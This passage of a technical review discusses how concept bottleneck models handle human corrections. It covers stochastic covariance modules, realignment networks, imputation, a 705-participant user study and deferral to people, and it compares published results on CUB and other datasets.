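$$\mu_R' = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_R' = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{SR}$$

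The value entered for "present" matters more here than in an ordinary CBM. If the program sets the belly's logit to 4.6, a probability of 99%, the breast's mean logit rises to almost 4, or about 98%, even though nobody has checked the breast. Mistaken corrections spread in the same way, and even a correct one can cause an error when a bird has a yellow belly and a white breast.

### Adding a covariance to a trained CBM

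Earlier stochastic CBMs had to be trained from scratch. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* instead uses a trained CBM's concept scores as the means and trains only a small module that supplies the covariance. To make a prediction, the model draws many sets of concept scores from the resulting distribution, turns each set into yes-or-no values, and averages the head's predictions across the sets.

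The training loss penalises wrong concepts and wrong answers, and includes a term that encourages most pairs of concepts to have no direct link. The simpler version of training makes no corrections. The other version sets a random 20% of the concepts to their true values, updates the rest, then computes the loss. It repeats this with 20 random sets for each training image.

The table gives results on CUB with a single covariance matrix for all images. The area under the intervention curve is scaled to a maximum of 1.

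| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Area, random order | Area, most uncertain first | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 0.893 | 0.955 | 2.0 hours |
| Stochastic CBM from scratch | 65.5% | 0.909 | 0.967 | 2.3 hours |
| Added module, trained without corrections | 68.4% | 0.908 | 0.968 | 12 minutes |
| Added module, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.885 | 0.971 | 3.9 hours |

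The module trained without corrections offers the better trade-off. It takes 12 minutes to train, slightly improves accuracy before any corrections, and makes corrections more effective under both policies. Training the module with corrections takes longer than training a stochastic CBM from scratch, which removes much of the reason to use a post-hoc method.

Changing the policy helps more than adding the module. Asking about the most uncertain concepts first raises the ordinary CBM's area by 0.062, while adding the module without changing the policy raises it by 0.013 to 0.015. Changing the policy is therefore the better first step for someone with a working CBM, and it requires no training.

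The module trained with corrections is also fragile. The paper's text says that both versions outperform the ordinary CBM when concepts are corrected in random order, but its table shows this version doing worse. During training, the researchers always set corrected concepts close to 0 or 1. When they instead used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's predictions, as Koh and colleagues had, the module's area fell to 0.904 even when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first.

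The area under the curve also depends heavily on corrections that nobody would make, because the curve continues until all 112 concepts are correct. For the first few corrections, the stochastic CBM trained from scratch improved faster than the module trained without corrections. The module trained with corrections overtook it only after about 20 corrections.

Users can also switch the module off and get exactly the original CBM's predictions, an advantage not shown in the table. This could help a hospital whose regulator has already approved the CBM.

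CUB is the only dataset in the paper, and its concepts are labeled by species, which makes related concepts easier to infer. The labels form at most 200 different combinations, so a few true values rule out most of them. Related concepts would be harder to infer in patients, whose findings vary even when they have the same disease.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting a concept also updates the unnamed variables, which should reduce the problem of outdated residuals. More generally, updating related concepts should give the head fewer implausible combinations of concepts, which are one suspected cause of harm from partial corrections. But a method can also reduce harm by weakening the effect of every correction, so *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) measures the gain from corrections as well as the harm.

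### Learning the relationships from few labels

The covariance module also learns from concept labels. The paper's experiments used all of CUB's concept labels, so they don't show how well the method works when labels are scarce.

With 112 concepts, someone would have to estimate how strongly the concepts are related in each of 6,216 pairs. If only 50 images have labels, about 5% of unrelated pairs will show a correlation stronger than 0.28 by chance, which could mean around 300 false links. Relationships between rare concepts are even harder to estimate, because two unrelated concepts that are each present in 5% of images will appear together less than once per 340 images on average. The penalty on links helps, but someone would have to choose its strength carefully and probably restrict the matrix to a few groups of concepts known to be related.

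Some of the labelled images would also need to be kept out of the concept layer's training. The covariance should capture which mistakes occur together, and a layer fitted to 50 images may make almost no mistakes on those 50.

Surrogate labels would provide enough labels but could introduce false relationships between concepts. With the VLM that labels all water as "boat", a person who correctly confirms that an image contains water would also raise the score for a boat that isn't there. To catch this error, someone would have to label images that contain one concept without the other, such as water without boats.

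### Realignment and imputation

Singhi and colleagues had already found a way to update related concepts without a covariance matrix. They train a small network that takes both corrected and uncorrected concept values, predicts better values for the uncorrected ones, and leaves the user's corrections unchanged. This realignment network can be added to a frozen CBM, but training it involves simulating long sequences of corrections and requires true concept labels.

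On CUB, correcting every concept gave 93.9% accuracy. The CBM reached this level after about 16 corrections with realignment and 24 without. On AwA2, it reached 98% after 12 corrections with realignment and 19 without. Realignment therefore reduced the number of corrections needed by about a third. The paper's headline figure of more than 70% refers to the concept error on AwA2, which fell tenfold after 16 corrections with realignment, compared with more than 60 without.

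The gain was much smaller on CelebA, where labels vary from photo to photo. Singhi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to CelebA having only eight concepts and noisy labels. Another possible explanation is that CUB and AwA2 label concepts by species, which makes related concepts unusually easy to predict.

Realignment helped much less when the program used the original predictions, rather than the updated values, to choose the next question. Once a birdwatcher has confirmed a white wing, asking about a white belly may add little, so the program should ask about something less predictable. The network also worked best when users followed the same policy for choosing questions as in its training.

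A simpler method fills in each unchecked concept with the average of the most similar concepts that the user has checked. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested it in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. When they measured similarity by how often concepts occur together in the training labels, accuracy on CUB improved if the user had checked between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. Outside that range, either too few concepts had been checked to fill in the others reliably, or few were left to fill in.

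The method lowered accuracy on CUB by up to 10% when it used the concepts' directions in the network's activations to measure their similarity. Some of these directions came from linear probes, as in many post-hoc CBMs. Two concepts can have similar directions in a backbone without occurring together, so the directions are a poor substitute for labels here. The method also discards the model's prediction for every concept it fills in, even when that prediction was right.

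Text may also provide relationships between concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) spreads corrections through a hierarchy of concepts and fixed 19% more wrong predictions than a label-free CBM. Giving the label-free CBM a hierarchy from WordNet made no difference, because only 101 of its 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 were in WordNet. The test used only misclassified images, so it couldn't measure how often such corrections would make a correct prediction wrong.

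*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) showed that changing correlated findings together fixed more wrong diagnoses of ARDS, a severe lung condition, than changing them separately. The researchers chose the three findings that had fixed the most errors when changed alone, so the result is close to a best case.

### A test with 705 people

All the results above come from simulated corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they can correct concepts themselves. Of the 705 online participants whose data they analysed, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph.

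Both models had a frozen pretrained encoder, a probe for each of six concepts, and a simple head. The bird probes were trained on the other 198 species in CUB, and the head on only 51 photographs of the two sparrows. Concept labels collected for one set of classes can therefore support a new task, though training these probes still took a large number of labels (28,470).

Each participant judged ten items. The model was right about eight of them, so it would have scored 80% on its own. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of support.

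| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted answer | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concepts than with no support, but being able to change the concepts made little or no difference on average. For sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, while the group that saw only the answer did not. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from each other in either task. The best groups scored only three percentage points above the model alone.

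About 35% of the participants who could change concepts never did. The others usually had good reason for their changes. For sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. Even for sparrows, participants left two-thirds of the wrong values uncorrected, whereas a simulated expert corrects every value it is asked about.

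Participants were right about sparrows 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. There was no such difference for emails. Excluding people who never changed a concept raised the sparrow score from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than when participants saw only the answer.

This comparison is no longer fair, because people who choose to interact may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion didn't help with emails, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But being careful might help people spot a striped chest without helping them judge the tone of an email.

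The sparrow study also excluded 38% of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group without support. The people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was.

Participants had to find the model's mistakes themselves, because the program didn't suggest which concepts to check. This is manageable with six concepts, but with 112 a user would need guidance. The study doesn't show how well the policies for choosing concepts would work with real people. People might also answer more often if the program prompted them directly.

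### Asking only when the person is likely to be right

A policy can also take the person's mistakes into account. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) do this in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, where the model learns when to predict a concept itself and when to leave it to a person. It makes the same choice for the final answer. For each one, the cost that training tries to reduce is

$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model answers and is wrong} \\ \lambda & \text{if the person answers and is right} \\ \lambda + 1 & \text{if the person answers and is wrong} \end{cases}$$

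and 0 if the model answers correctly. Here λ is the price of asking.

Suppose the model is right about a belly colour 85% of the time and the birdwatcher 95% of the time. The expected loss is 0.15 if the model answers and λ + 0.05 if the birdwatcher does, where λ is the penalty for asking. Asking is worthwhile if λ is below 0.10. If the birdwatcher is right only 80% of the time, asking is never worthwhile, even when λ is zero.

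On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible answers about concepts using the uncertainty that the original annotators recorded. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and allowing queries about concepts gave no advantage over allowing queries only about the species. In one example, though, the model queried 5 of the 112 concepts for a sparrow partly hidden by grass. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but together they corrected the species prediction.

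Letting a model ask a person for the final answer helped when the concept list was incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the listed concepts couldn't separate deer from cats. When there was no penalty for asking, a model that could ask about both concepts and final answers reached 98.4% accuracy, with a person giving about 18% of the final answers. A model that could ask only about concepts reached 90.7%.

Pugnana and colleagues treat concepts as independent, so a person's answer about the belly doesn't affect whether the model defers to a person on the breast. They also set the same penalty for deferring on a concept as on the final answer, although they expect concepts to be easier to correct. The larger obstacle for a model without concept labels is that learning when a person is likely to be wrong requires that person's answers for the training images as well as the true values.
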